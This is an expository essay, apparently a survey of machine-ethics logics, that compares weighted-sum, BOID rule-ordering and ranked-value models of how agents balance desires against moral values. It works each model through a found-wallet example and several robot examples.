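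If m takes only whole numbers, a difference of 8 against 2 in desire is decisive when m is at most 3, and the same difference in value is decisive when m is at least 7. For a given m and max, only the gap between the two strengths matters. Desires alone are decisive when (max − m) × gap is greater than m × max, and values alone are decisive when m × gap is greater than (max − m) × max. With a max of 10, the limits are as follows.

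| Gap in strength | Desires decide alone if m is | Values decide alone if m is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 1 | at least 9 |
| 4 | at most 2 | at least 8 |
| 6 | at most 3 | at least 7 |
| 8 | at most 4 | at least 6 |
| 10 | at most 4 | at least 6 |

Even the largest possible gap isn't enough for an agent whose m is exactly 5. For everyone in the middle, we need both scores. If the supporter's m is 5, his stronger desire for the final gives that option a lead of 5 × 6 = 30, and the food bank wins only if its ideality is more than 6 points higher. If his m is 4, the lead is 36, and the food bank's ideality must be more than 9 points higher.

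These conditions are sufficient for a preference but not necessary. Ruth's desirability scores are 10 for keeping the wallet and 4 for leaving it at the counter. The gap is 6, so her desires alone guarantee that she prefers keeping it only if m is at most 3. But she prefers keeping it whenever m is below 6, because the guarantee allows for an ideality of 10 and leaving the wallet at the counter has an ideality of only 4.

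The conditions follow from the weighted sum but don't imply it. They are never met when m is 5, so an agent in the middle of the scale could combine her desires and values by a quite different rule without violating them. Someone can therefore accept Lorini's results about strongly hedonistic and strongly moral agents without accepting the weighted sum for other agents.

### Ruth's choice

With max at 10, the scores for Ruth's three options are:

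- Keep the wallet: (10 − m) × 10 + m × 0 = 100 − 10m
- Leave it at the counter: (10 − m) × 4 + m × 4 = 40
- Return it in person: (10 − m) × 0 + m × 10 = 10m

| m | Keep | Counter | Return | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | keep |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 20 | keep |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 40 | keep |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 50 | keep or return |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 60 | return |
| 8 | 20 | 40 | 80 | return |
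| 10 | 0 | 40 | 100 | return |

Ruth keeps the wallet if her moral weight is below 5 and returns it in person if it is above 5. At exactly 5 she is indifferent between the two. She never leaves it at the counter, because at least one of the other options always scores 50 or more.

The counter's place in the ranking still changes. It comes second when m is below 4 or above 6, and last when m is between 4 and 6. If Ruth gives her desires and her values equal weight, she likes the counter, which is the compromise, least.

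### A common scale for pleasure and goodness

The weighted sum requires desirability and ideality to be in comparable units, because changing the size of a point can alter the predicted choice, unlike shifting the zero point. Suppose someone scores ideality out of 20 instead of 10, so that Ruth's options get 0, 8 and 20, though nothing about Ruth has changed. If her m is 4, returning the wallet now has a utility of 80 and keeping it still has 60, so the formula predicts that she returns it. On the old scores, it predicted that she would keep it. The switch to returning it now comes at an m of 3⅓.

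Lorini measures the strength of both desires and moral values on one scale from 0 to max. This fixes the units only if max has a definite meaning. It could stand for the strongest desire and the strongest value that a particular agent has. Then a man whose strongest desire is a mild one for a second biscuit would score that desire at max, and his m would have to be high just to represent the fact that he wouldn't steal to get the biscuit. Alternatively, max could stand for the strongest desire and the strongest value that anyone has. This makes m more comparable between people, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's desires and of their moral convictions.

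Ruth's behavior gives some information about the rate of exchange. If she returns wallets containing 50 pounds and keeps those containing 500, there is presumably an amount in between at which she is indifferent. But that amount depends on both the units and her moral weight, so it can't be used to determine the weight alone. The designer of an artificial agent doesn't have this problem, because she chooses both. For people, the problem is one more reason to measure values independently of the choices that m is supposed to explain.

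### One weight for every value

Lorini's m multiplies an agent's total ideality, so it strengthens or weakens all her values at once. Many people don't seem to be like this. A passenger might never take what belongs to someone else, however tempting, but do almost nothing to help a stranger. Lorini can describe him by giving high strength to the value that the wallet isn't stolen and low strength to the value that its owner is certain to get it back. This description fits only if he thinks helping strangers matters little. If he sincerely thinks it matters a great deal but isn't moved by it, the theory needs a separate m for each value.

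*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) gives every value its own weight. An agent has a value profile, which records how important each value is to her in general, and a separate set of weights for how each value bears on a particular proposition. For example, she may think honesty is extremely important but that keeping a cheap umbrella left on a bus has little to do with it. A proposition belongs to the agent's view of the world only if it is compatible with the weights her profile gives to all her values.

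This describes moral values in more detail than Lorini's theory does, but it doesn't explain how they combine with desires. The weights represent importance, so they correspond to the strengths k and g in his formulas rather than to m. A passenger with an admirable profile could still keep the wallet, and explaining why would require his desires and some account of how they compete with the profile.

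Values can also change while an agent's moral weight stays the same. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) studies how agents' knowledge, values and preferences are related. One operation in this logic, value expansion, adds new values to an agent's existing ones, which changes her preferences.

The effect can be large in the weighted sum. Take a passenger with Ruth's desires and an m of 7 who cares only that the wallet isn't stolen. His ideality scores are 0 for keeping it and 4 each for the other two options. Keeping it has a utility of 30, leaving it at the counter 40, and returning it in person 28, so he leaves it at the counter. Now suppose a friend persuades him that he ought to make certain the owner gets it back. The ideality score for returning it in person rises to 10 and the utility to 70, so he misses his train to return it. His choice changed because his ideality scores changed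 while his m stayed at 7, but an observer who saw him at the counter one month and on the owner's doorstep the next might conclude that he had become more sensitive to morality.

### Is moral sensitivity a fixed trait?

In Lorini's theory, moral sensitivity is a lasting trait, but desires are not. In his article in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, he follows the psychologist Abraham Maslow in tracing desires to basic needs, such as water, safety, love and self-esteem. When a person's body lacks water, she feels uneasy and comes to desire a drink, because drinking has removed that uneasiness before. A robot's designer decides what activates its desires. For example, a robot that looks after an elderly man might acquire the desire to give him his medicine at four o'clock every day.

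A person with a fixed moral weight can still behave well one day and badly the next, because her desires change. Suppose a hiker with an m of 5 finds another walker's water bottle. Leaving it alone has an ideality of 6 and a desirability of 0, so its utility is 30. When she is only slightly thirsty, drinking from it has a desirability of 3 and a utility of 15. When she is parched, the desirability is 9 and the utility 45. She therefore leaves the bottle when slightly thirsty and drinks from it when parched, although she has the same values and gives them the same weight. The theory can explain some lapses this way, but it less easily explains a lapse in which the temptation was no stronger than usual.

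Letting m vary with the situation could explain such a lapse. If the hiker's m fell to 3 when she was tired, even her slight thirst would lead her to drink, because drinking would have a utility of 21 and leaving the bottle 18.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) develops a related model with shifting weights. The weights measure an agent's confidence in different moral theories, not how she balances morality against desire. She multiplies each theory's evaluation of an action by her confidence in that theory and adds up the results, which the philosopher William MacAskill called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The paper adds the idea that her confidence can depend on the context.

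In one example, an agent called FROBO chooses between two rooms. A utilitarian evaluation gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while an evaluation by moral rules gives them 0 and 3. The weights depend on context. The utilitarian evaluation and the rules have weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the right room. The left room therefore scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO picks the right room. The right room would also have won if FROBO had used either pair of weights for both rooms, by 2.4 to 0.2 or by 1.2 to 0.6. With other scores, using different weights for each room could have reversed the result.

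Allowing m this flexibility would greatly weaken the theory's predictions. If Ruth's m can be anything on a given day, the theory is compatible with her keeping the wallet and with her returning it, so it predicts neither. If m can also differ between options, as FROBO's weights do, even the counter can have the highest utility. For example, if m is 8 for keeping the wallet and 2 for returning it, each has a utility of 20, compared with 40 for the counter. A contextual theory would need independent rules for when m changes and by how much, such as a rule that fatigue lowers it. Lorini's fixed m is probably too simple to describe people accurately, but it does rule out some choices.

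### A priority level in place of a weight

A designer who sets m for a robot may want to guarantee that it never gives up any safety to finish its task. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut with a desirability of 10 and an ideality of 9, or a perfectly safe route with a desirability of 0, because it would arrive too late to deliver anything, and an ideality of 10. Even with an m of 9, the short cut scores 91 and the safe route scores 90. The only whole-number m that rules out the short cut is 10, but then the robot has no preference for finishing its task even when it can do so in perfect safety. An m of 9.5 would work for these scores, but a finer scale for ideality could represent smaller breaches of safety, and the designer would have to raise m again.

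*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) starts from assumptions very close to Lorini's. Desires and values compete, and an agent's degree of morality reflects her disposition to fulfil her values at the expense of her desires. But here the agent's values have priority levels, and her degree of morality, written μ, determines the level at which her desires join them, rather than acting as a multiplier. The lower μ is, the higher the priority of her desires. If her values occupy two levels, μ can be 1, 2 or 3, and at 3 her desires have the lowest priority.

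The designer can then restrict the range of μ so that the robot's goal never overrides its safety values. The goal can still break ties between plans that fulfil those values equally well, so a robot with the highest degree of morality will deliver the parcel whenever it can do so safely. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) also uses priority levels, to study when an agent is responsible for fulfilling or violating a value. For simplicity, it gives all agents the same values.

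With two levels of values, this approach allows only three degrees of morality, so it cannot distinguish finely between agents. And if keeping promises is a single value that an agent either fulfils or violates, no setting of μ describes a person who would break a promise for a million pounds but not for ten. A weighted sum can describe her, because a large enough gain in desirability can outweigh a fixed loss of ideality.

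## How do competing motives become goals and intentions?

A weighted sum or a set of priority levels ranks an agent's options. Ruth might rank returning the wallet first, but she still has to decide to do it, walk away from the platform and keep going when she hears her train pull in. Much formal work on these later steps starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model.

### The BDI model

The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can keep wanting both to hear a concert tonight and to stay at home. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing the two, works out how to get there and turns down a dinner invitation for the same time. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes this as filtering options through a commitment the agent has already made.

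Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in logic as choice with commitment. Roughly, an agent who intends something has chosen a future that contains it, and she keeps to that choice until she believes she has succeeded or can't succeed. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff represented beliefs, goals and intentions by separate sets of possible futures, and distinguished agents by how firmly they hold their intentions. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when she believes she has fulfilled it, while an open-minded agent also drops it when she no longer has the goal behind it.

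Neither logic represented moral motives separately, because both concentrated on how agents pursue goals and gave little account of where those goals come from. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg complain that traditional BDI models usually include either desires or goals but not both, and so neglect how one gives rise to the other. According to *Motivational Attitudes of Agents*, the two logics did not fully explain even how goals lead to intentions, though they imposed some constraints on that step.

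A designer could still add morality to a BDI agent in two ways. One is to list moral values among the desires, but then the model wouldn't distinguish Ruth's wish for the cash from her conviction that she shouldn't steal it. The other is to build the values in as constraints, which the agent would obey whenever it could, without ever deciding whether to.

### From preference to intention

In his article in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Lorini connects desires to intentions through goals, which he defines in terms of preference. To have a goal, an agent must believe it is possible and prefer achieving it to not achieving it, other things being equal. A goal is also motivating if she prefers every situation she can envisage in which she achieves it to every one in which she doesn't.

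In Lorini's example, Mary wants to buy a Nikon reflex camera and to spend no more than 300 euros. At the shop she finds that every Nikon costs more than that. She can envisage four situations but believes only three are possible.

| Mary's ranking | Buys a Nikon | Spends 300 euros or less | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

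Buying a Nikon is one of her goals because she prefers the first situation to the second and the third to the fourth, and the situations in each pair differ only in whether she buys the camera. It isn't a motivating goal, because she prefers the second situation, where she saves her money and has no Nikon, to the third, where she overspends on one. She prefers both situations where she stays within 300 euros to both where she doesn't, so staying within 300 euros is a motivating goal, and she therefore buys nothing.

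Motivating goals are rarer than this example suggests. Suppose Ruth can envisage every combination of the four things that matter to her: the cash, the train, the wallet not being stolen and the owner's certain return of it. In one lucky combination, the owner turns up on the platform before her train leaves. By the weighted sum, all four are goals if her moral weight m is between 0 and 10. For the cash to be a motivating goal, having the cash and nothing else would have to beat having everything except the cash:

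6 × (10 − m) > 4 × (10 − m) + 10m.

This is true only if m is below about 1.7. Likewise, the owner's certain return of the wallet is motivating only if m is above about 8.3, and the other two goals are never motivating. At an m of 7, none of the four goals is motivating for Ruth, yet she returns the wallet according to the weighted sum.

We could instead compare only the three options Ruth has. At an m of 7, returning the wallet scores 70, the counter 40 and keeping it 30, so the owner being certain to get it back becomes motivating. But returning the wallet is also the only option in which Ruth misses her train, so missing the train passes the same test. Missing the train isn't one of her goals, since other things being equal she would rather catch it. We therefore need the comparison with other things equal to separate what Ruth is after from what merely comes with it.

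Lorini adds a criterion of rationality to get from goals to a decision, and the choice of criterion can matter as much as the preferences. Suppose Ruth's m is 4 and her train may be delayed long enough for her to return the wallet and still catch it. Keeping the wallet scores 60 either way. Returning it scores 40 if the train is on time and 64 if it is delayed. If Ruth considers only the worst case, she keeps the wallet, and if she considers only the best, she returns it. If she maximises expected utility, she returns it when she thinks the chance of a delay is more than five in six. A satisficer takes any option that scores above some acceptable level, so with a level of 35 she might do either.

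The resulting intention is present-directed if Ruth sets off for the owner's house at once. If she plans to go after work, it is future-directed, and she will carry it out then unless she reconsiders.

### Rules in place of scores

*The BOID Architecture*, by Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, takes a different approach that needs no utilities. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component of the agent and consists of conditional rules, such as the belief rule "if it rains, the streets are wet". The rules are defaults, so the agent applies each one unless it conflicts with something she has already concluded. An obligation is a rule about what the agent ought to do. It may come from outside, so it represents one of her moral values only if she has adopted it as her own.

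The components pass their conclusions to one another so that the agent can consider all the effects of an action before committing to it. But Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, argue that the components should treat their input differently. The belief component's conclusions should include what the agent has observed, while the desire component shouldn't turn beliefs into desires. For example, a person may want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without wanting the pain.

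The agent generates her goals as follows:

1. She starts with the set of facts she has observed.
2. She finds every rule whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion would add something new without contradicting the set.
3. She applies the rule with the highest priority and adds its conclusion to the set.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule is left to apply.

The final set, called an extension, contains the agent's beliefs and candidate goals. A planner then looks for actions that achieve the goals. If two conflicting rules have the same priority, the procedure produces two extensions. For example, someone who wants both to sell her car and to keep it has two rival sets of goals.

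A rule that fires early can block a later one, but not the reverse, so the order of the components determines which motives take precedence. Broersen and colleagues call an agent realistic if her beliefs come first, which leaves six ways to order her obligations, intentions and desires. An agent is stable if her intentions override her desires and obligations, selfish if her desires override her obligations, and social if her obligations override her desires. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre also classify agents by the order in which the components produce their output.

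### Ruth's rules

Ruth can be described with four rules about what to do, all of which apply at the station:

- Desire: if she finds a wallet, she keeps it.
- Desire: she catches her train.
- Obligation: if she finds a wallet, she returns it in person.
- Fallback obligation: if she finds a wallet and won't return it in person, she leaves it at the counter.

She also believes that she can do only one of the three things with the wallet, and that she can't both return it in person and catch her train.

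Suppose first that she has no prior intentions and is selfish. Her desire to keep the wallet fires first, so she adds keeping it to her set. She then infers from her beliefs that she won't return it or leave it at the counter, which blocks both obligations. Her desire to catch the train also fires, so she keeps the wallet and catches the train. If she is social, her obligation to return the wallet fires first. She then infers from her beliefs that she won't keep the wallet or catch the train, which blocks both desires, and she returns the wallet.

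Now suppose she arrived at the station already intending to catch the train, and that her intentions come before her obligations and her obligations before her desires. The intention fires first. She concludes that she won't return the wallet in person, which blocks the main obligation but meets the condition of the fallback. She therefore leaves the wallet at the counter, and this blocks her desire to keep it. With the same intention, the six orders give these results:

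| Order after beliefs | What Ruth does |
|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | leaves it at the counter |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | keeps it |
| Obligations, intentions, desires | returns it |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | returns it |
| Desires, intentions, obligations | keeps it |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | keeps it |

With Ruth's scores, the weighted sum never selects the counter. BOID can select it because an earlier commitment removes the best moral option and leaves the second best. Logicians call this fallback a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only when the agent violates another obligation. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss Roderick Chisholm's standard example in the same issue of the *Journal of Applied Logics* as Lorini's paper. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he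 doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go. These four sentences seem consistent and independent, but in the traditional logic of obligation they either contradict each other or one follows from another. BOID's procedure handles Ruth's case more easily because the fallback can't apply until she has ruled out returning the wallet.

The result at the counter also exposes a weakness. Ruth may have formed her intention only because she wanted to get home. Her desire to catch the train would have lost to her obligation, but it won once she adopted it as an intention. Bratman had good reason to make intentions somewhat resistant to new considerations, since nobody could carry out a plan if she reconsidered it every minute. But it doesn't follow that an agent should keep a plan made for convenience after discovering a duty that conflicts with it. A designer could avoid this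 by having the agent reconsider an intention whenever a new obligation conflicts with it, but the order of the components alone doesn't make the agent do so.

### Keeping desires out of beliefs

BOID extends Richmond Thomason's earlier logic, BDP (beliefs, desires and plans). Thomason's logic has no obligations, so Ruth's duty to return the wallet would have to appear among her desires. He mainly wanted to prevent wishful thinking. Someone who believes that it will rain and that rain will make her wet has to conclude that she will get wet, however much she wants to stay dry. Beliefs also override desires in BOID for this reason.

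A desire can conflict with a belief and still be realistic. Broersen and colleagues (2005) give the example of an agent who believes her fence is white and desires it to be green. The belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, so she can realistically pursue the desire by painting the fence. Under the test of realism they propose, adding a desire must not remove a belief the agent would have had without it. Suppose a man believes that it will rain, and also believes that it never rains when he carries an umbrella. If he wants to carry one, he may do so, but he isn't entitled to conclude that it won't rain.

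Giving beliefs priority over desires doesn't prevent all wishful thinking, as an example of Thomason's shows. A customer wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that she can have it only if the café has some. If we write this belief as an ordinary rule, "if I have decaf, decaf is available", her desire fires first, and the belief then leads her to conclude that the café has decaf. This conclusion also passes the test of realism, because it contradicts none of her earlier beliefs.

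Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) solve the problem in *BOID*\* by reversing such rules. Their rule is that *in order to* have decaf, the agent needs decaf to be available. She now uses her desire to derive a condition that she has to check, and she can pursue the goal only if her observations or other beliefs show that the condition is met. The reversal also helps with planning, because an agent who wants dinner can work back to buying pasta, and from there to going to the supermarket. The original rules started with the trip to the supermarket and left its purpose unexplained.

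Other architectures divide motives differently. Dignum and colleagues represent desires, obligations and norms separately from goals, and study how an agent generates goals from all three and maintains them. The BIO agents of Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo have beliefs, intentions and obligations but no separate desires, so Ruth's wish for the cash would count only once she intended to keep it. Their logic also resolves conflicts by ranking rules, but if two conflicting rules are equally strong, the agent draws neither conclusion, whereas a BOID agent would get two rival sets of goals.

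### Is an order of motives too coarse?

A social agent in BOID puts every obligation above every desire. If she ought to hand in a cheap umbrella that someone left on the platform, she will miss the last train home to do it. A selfish agent will ignore a drowning child if saving him would spoil her shoes. Hardly anyone is like either of them, so a fixed order between types of motive can't accurately describe most people.

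The natural reply is to rank individual rules. In BOID*, a priority function assigns a number to each rule, so an agent can put some obligations above her desires and others below them. This makes room for a very ordinary passenger, who would never steal but won't miss his train for a stranger. Suppose his rules come in this order:

1. He doesn't keep a wallet that isn't his (obligation).
2. He catches his train (desire).
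3. He returns a wallet in person (obligation).
4. If he won't return it in person, he leaves it at the counter (fallback obligation).
5. He keeps the cash (desire).

The first rule excludes keeping the wallet and the second excludes returning it in person, so the fallback applies and he goes to the counter. The rules produce this result even if he has no prior intention. Neither order of types would do so in that case, since putting all his obligations first makes him return the wallet and putting all his desires first makes him keep it. He resembles the passenger who posed a problem for Lorini's single moral weight.

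The reply successfully defends rules, but it loses most of what made agent types attractive, because five rules can be ranked in 120 ways and "social" or "selfish" no longer describes an agent who mixes the two. Pandžić and colleagues themselves assume a simple order for most of their paper, with beliefs first, obligations and intentions tied second, and desires last.

Ranking the rules also doesn't explain why one outranks another. Pandžić and colleagues discuss a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID can give the right answer if the designer assigns the duty to help a higher priority, but the model doesn't include the reason for that priority. Pandžić and colleagues add rules that connect each duty to its purpose. The woman ought to help the child in order to save a life, and she ought to meet her friend in order not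 to break a promise. Her reasoning is more explicit because she can compare these purposes, although she still needs to know that a life matters more than a promise.

Even a complete ranking of rules has the same trouble with amounts as priority levels do. To describe a passenger who would miss his train to return 500 pounds but not 5, the ranking needs two rules, one above catching the train and one below it. And since the rules apply one at a time, weak motives can't combine to outweigh a stronger one. If neither the train nor the rain alone would stop him from returning the wallet but both together would, the ranking needs another rule for the combination. A weighted sum handles both cases without extra rules.

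### Goals from values at stake

*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) combines the two approaches, using rules to generate goals and sums to choose between plans. Each value in the model has a list of violation conditions. When the agent believes that one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake" and she adopts the moral goal of restoring it. This explains why a moral goal arises when it does. If "someone has lost his property" is a violation condition of one of Ruth's values, finding the wallet at the station gives her the goal of returning it to its owner, which she didn't have when she arrived.

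The agent then predicts how each plan would make her feel. She expects joy from achieving her personal goals, distress from making other personal goals unachievable, pride from restoring a value and self-reproach from putting one at stake:

utility = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach).

Joy and distress depend on how important the goals are. Pride and self-reproach depend on how important the value is to the agent and how widely her society shares it. The intensity of each emotion is multiplied by the plan's probability of success and divided by the effort the plan takes.

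In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate candy and can either steal Mary's or ask her for it. Suppose the candy has an importance of 0.9, and honesty scores 0.7 for its importance to Max and 0.5 for how far society shares it. Stealing has a 90 per cent chance of success, asking has a 50 per cent chance, and each takes one unit of effort. Stealing brings a joy of 0.81 and a self-reproach of 1.08, for a total of −0.27. Asking brings a joy of 0.45 and no self-reproach, so he asks. If honesty scored only 0.2 and 0.1, his self-reproach would fall to 0.27, and he would steal because the total for stealing would be 0.54, compared with 0.45 for asking.

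Oddly, the formula halves the self-reproach for a theft that takes twice the effort and assigns hardly any to one that will probably fail, although most people would feel guilty about a failed attempt too. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model and recognised that they still needed to test its equations against human behaviour.

Ferreira's account, published in September 2026 and written with AI assistants in mind, puts desires, goals, norms and tasks in one pool rather than in separate components. The agent's intentions are the members of the pool she has committed to. Each intention has a target, a priority, conditions for keeping it and for ending it, and a list of permissible ways to pursue it. An intention can stay inactive until the situation calls for it. When several intentions are timely, the agent acts on the one the situation calls for most strongly, after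 weighting by priority.

At this stage, it makes no difference whether an intention began as a desire or a norm, so the theory has no selfish or social types, only agents with different priorities. But Ferreira's account, which is purely theoretical, also allows hard constraints that remove forbidden behaviour before the agent chooses. How a designer represents a moral consideration therefore matters a great deal. "Don't keep other people's property" could be a norm in the pool, which a more pressing desire might defeat, or a constraint that no desire can defeat.

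## Can a ranking of values replace a weight?

In Ferreira's account, a designer can use either a norm that a pressing desire might defeat or a constraint that no desire can defeat. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, by Umberto Grandi, Emiliano Lorini, Timothy Parker and Rachid Alami, provides an intermediate option by using priority levels to rank an agent's desires among its values. The desires override the values ranked below them but not those ranked above.

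### Values as statements about a plan

The model is meant for robots and evaluates plans, which are sequences of actions. It assumes that the robot knows its surroundings and that each action has only one possible result, so a plan and a starting situation determine everything that happens. A value is a formula of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two most useful are G ("from now on") and F ("at some point"). "Humans are never harmed" becomes G ¬harmed, where ¬ means "not", and "the dog gets a walk" becomes F walked. A formula is either true or false of everything that happens under a plan, so a plan either satisfies a value or violates it.

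Sometimes no plan satisfies every value. Choosing the plan that gives up the fewest values isn't enough to resolve these conflicts. Suppose a robot has one value against killing people and another against leaving doors open, and it can avoid killing someone only by leaving a door open. Either choice gives up exactly one value. Putting the person's life on a higher level solves this problem.

There are two ways to compare plans on a level. By inclusion, a plan is better if it satisfies every value on that level that the other plan satisfies, and at least one more. By number, a plan is better if it satisfies more of them. Suppose one plan keeps two promises and another keeps only a third. The first plan is better by number. Neither is better by inclusion, and lower levels can't decide between them because the two plans aren't tied.

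### The degree of morality

An agent's degree of morality, μ, determines where her desires rank relative to her values. If there are two levels of values, her desires rank first when μ is 1, between the two levels when μ is 2, and last when μ is 3.

The paper's example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When someone blocks its way, it can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It wants to reach its destination and to do so without delay. Far from the theatre, the robot asks the person to move if μ is 3 and sounds the horn if μ is 2. Near the theatre, it asks in both cases, because avoiding danger still comes first. It would sound the horn there only if μ were 1, so the designer should allow only 2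 and 3.

The paper suggests lowering μ from 3 to 2 when the blood is for an operation in progress. This is sensible engineering, but it changes what μ measures, since a robot is no less moral when it hurries to save a patient. The delivery matters more because a life depends on it, and a designer could represent this directly by adding a high-ranking value for the patient's survival.

A computer can easily compare two given plans by working out what happens under each and checking every value in turn. Finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans to consider. Even recognising that some values conflict is PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning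 has the same complexity, so the difficulty does not come from the ranking, but a robot may still have to settle for a plan that is not the best by its own values.

The ranking does make choices easier to explain, because whenever one plan beats another, the result depends on a single level. If a visitor asks why the robot didn't sound its horn outside the theatre, the answer is that sounding it would have been dangerous. With a weighted sum, the answer would be that the plan it chose had a higher total.

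### Ruth's degree of morality

Suppose Ruth's first value is that the wallet isn't stolen, and her second is that the owner is certain to get it back. Her desires are to have the cash and to catch the train.

- If μ is 1, her desires come first. Keeping the wallet satisfies both of them, so she keeps it.
- If μ is 2, not stealing comes first and rules out keeping the wallet. The other two options are tied on that value, and her desires come next. She can catch her train only if she leaves the wallet at the counter, so she leaves it there.
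- If μ is 3, both values come before her desires, and only returning the wallet in person satisfies both.

The weighted sum never selected the compromise with Ruth's original scores, but now it does at the middle setting. At μ = 2, Ruth acts like the ordinary passenger, who wouldn't steal but won't miss a train for a stranger. BOID needed a ranking of individual rules to describe that passenger without a prior intention.

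This result depends on how she ranks her two values:

| Ruth's values | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stealing above certain return | keep | counter | return |
| Certain return above not stealing | keep | return | return |
| Both on one level | keep | return | not available |

A ranking also handles ties better. In the weighted sum, a purely hedonistic passenger at the counter doesn't care whether he mentions the name on the owner's card. In the ranking with μ at 1, he mentions it, because his desires are tied and his values break the tie.

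The main drawback of μ is that all the desires move together, so it can't describe someone who would break a promise for a million pounds but not for ten.

### Preference without levels

In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini uses no levels. One situation is at least as good as another for an agent if and only if it satisfies every one of her values that the other satisfies. He accepts that some goals come from desires but leaves them out to focus on those that come from values. By her values alone, Ruth ranks returning the wallet first, the counter second and keeping it last.

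Other agents' options may be incomparable. Lorini describes Ann, an intensive-care doctor who values saving each of two patients but may not have the equipment to save both. Saving the first satisfies one value and saving the second satisfies another, so neither option is at least as good as the other. Lorini counts a situation among an agent's best alternatives if no other is better, so Ann can rationally choose to save either patient.

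Incomparability is different from indifference. Suppose Ann also values phoning a patient's family, and has time to do so only if she saves the first patient. If she had been indifferent between the patients, the phone call would make her prefer to save the first. When the options are compared by inclusion, they remain incomparable, since saving the second patient still satisfies a value that saving the first doesn't. As future work, Lorini proposes a version that counts the values each option satisfies, which would favor saving the first patient because of the phone call. Lorini notes that this version makes sense only if all the values have equal weight.

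In Ruth's case, only the levels decide between the options. Suppose we drop them and treat her two desires as two more values. Each option then satisfies exactly two of the four values. Keeping the wallet gets her the cash and the train, the counter gets her the train without stealing, and returning the wallet satisfies both moral values. The three options are therefore incomparable by inclusion and tied by number.

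One of Lorini's own examples also raises a problem for his rule. Mary is giving a party and thinks it would be good to invite Ann and good to invite Bob, but not to invite both, because they have just split up. His logic can express this combination of values. But if Mary's only values are that Ann is invited and that Bob is invited, a party with both guests satisfies both values and is therefore ideal. To avoid this result, she needs a third value, that Ann and Bob don't meet. Inviting only Ann, inviting only Bob and inviting both then each satisfy a different two of the three values, and all three options are incomparable.

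### When the result depends on other people

Lorini's rule compares whole situations, including what other agents do in them. In another of his examples, two robots need to clear an obstacle from their charging station. Each wants a full battery and doesn't want to exploit the other by leaving it the work. A situation is ideal for a robot if its battery is charged and it helped clear the obstacle, whether or not the other robot helped. Each robot can therefore rationally choose to clear the obstacle, but it can't rationally leave the job to the other. In other cases, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

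*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) returns to ranked values and considers agents who don't know each other's plans. An optimistic agent compares the best possible results of her plans, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst. Suppose Ruth's second value is only that the owner gets his wallet back, which depends on the clerk if she leaves it at the counter. Her desires rank last. If she is optimistic, leaving the wallet at the counter and returning it in person satisfy her values equally well, so she leaves it at the counter to catch her train. If she is pessimistic, she assumes the clerk will lose it and returns it herself. Her degree of morality is 3 in both cases, so an observer could mistake her optimism for a weaker concern for morality.

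In the paper, an agent can also compare plans by how blameworthy each would make her, either for violations she brought about or for violations she could have prevented.

All the agents in the paper share one ranking of values, and reordering it can change what they do. An example is a childcare robot with one toy and two children to look after. Its first priority is that each child has a toy, its second is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and its third is that the children have equal numbers of toys. The robot gives the toy to one of the children. If the first and third priorities are swapped, it keeps the toy, because equality now comes first and the children are equal when neither has a toy. Under the original ranking, the robot has no reason to prefer one child to the other. Giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth are incomparable if the options are compared by inclusion,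 and tied if they are compared by number.

### Categories and principles

A ranking can also use broad moral categories. In *Logic and Games for Ethical Agents in Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Sun and Robaldo (2015) classify actions by their status under a set of norms and combine this status with each action's utility, the total weight of the goals it achieves. The norms are social rules, so they represent an agent's moral values only if she accepts them.

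Suppose the law forbids keeping a found wallet and expressly permits returning it in person, but has no rule about handing it in at a counter. Returning it in person then has the highest status, handing it in at a counter comes next because it isn't forbidden, and keeping it comes last. Ruth's desirability scores of 10, 4 and 0 can serve as her utilities.

| Type of agent | Compares first | Then | Ruth's choice |
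|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | utility | status | keep |
| Negatively impartial | whether an action is forbidden | utility | counter |
| Positively impartial | whether an action is expressly permitted | utility | return |
| Moral | full status | utility | return |

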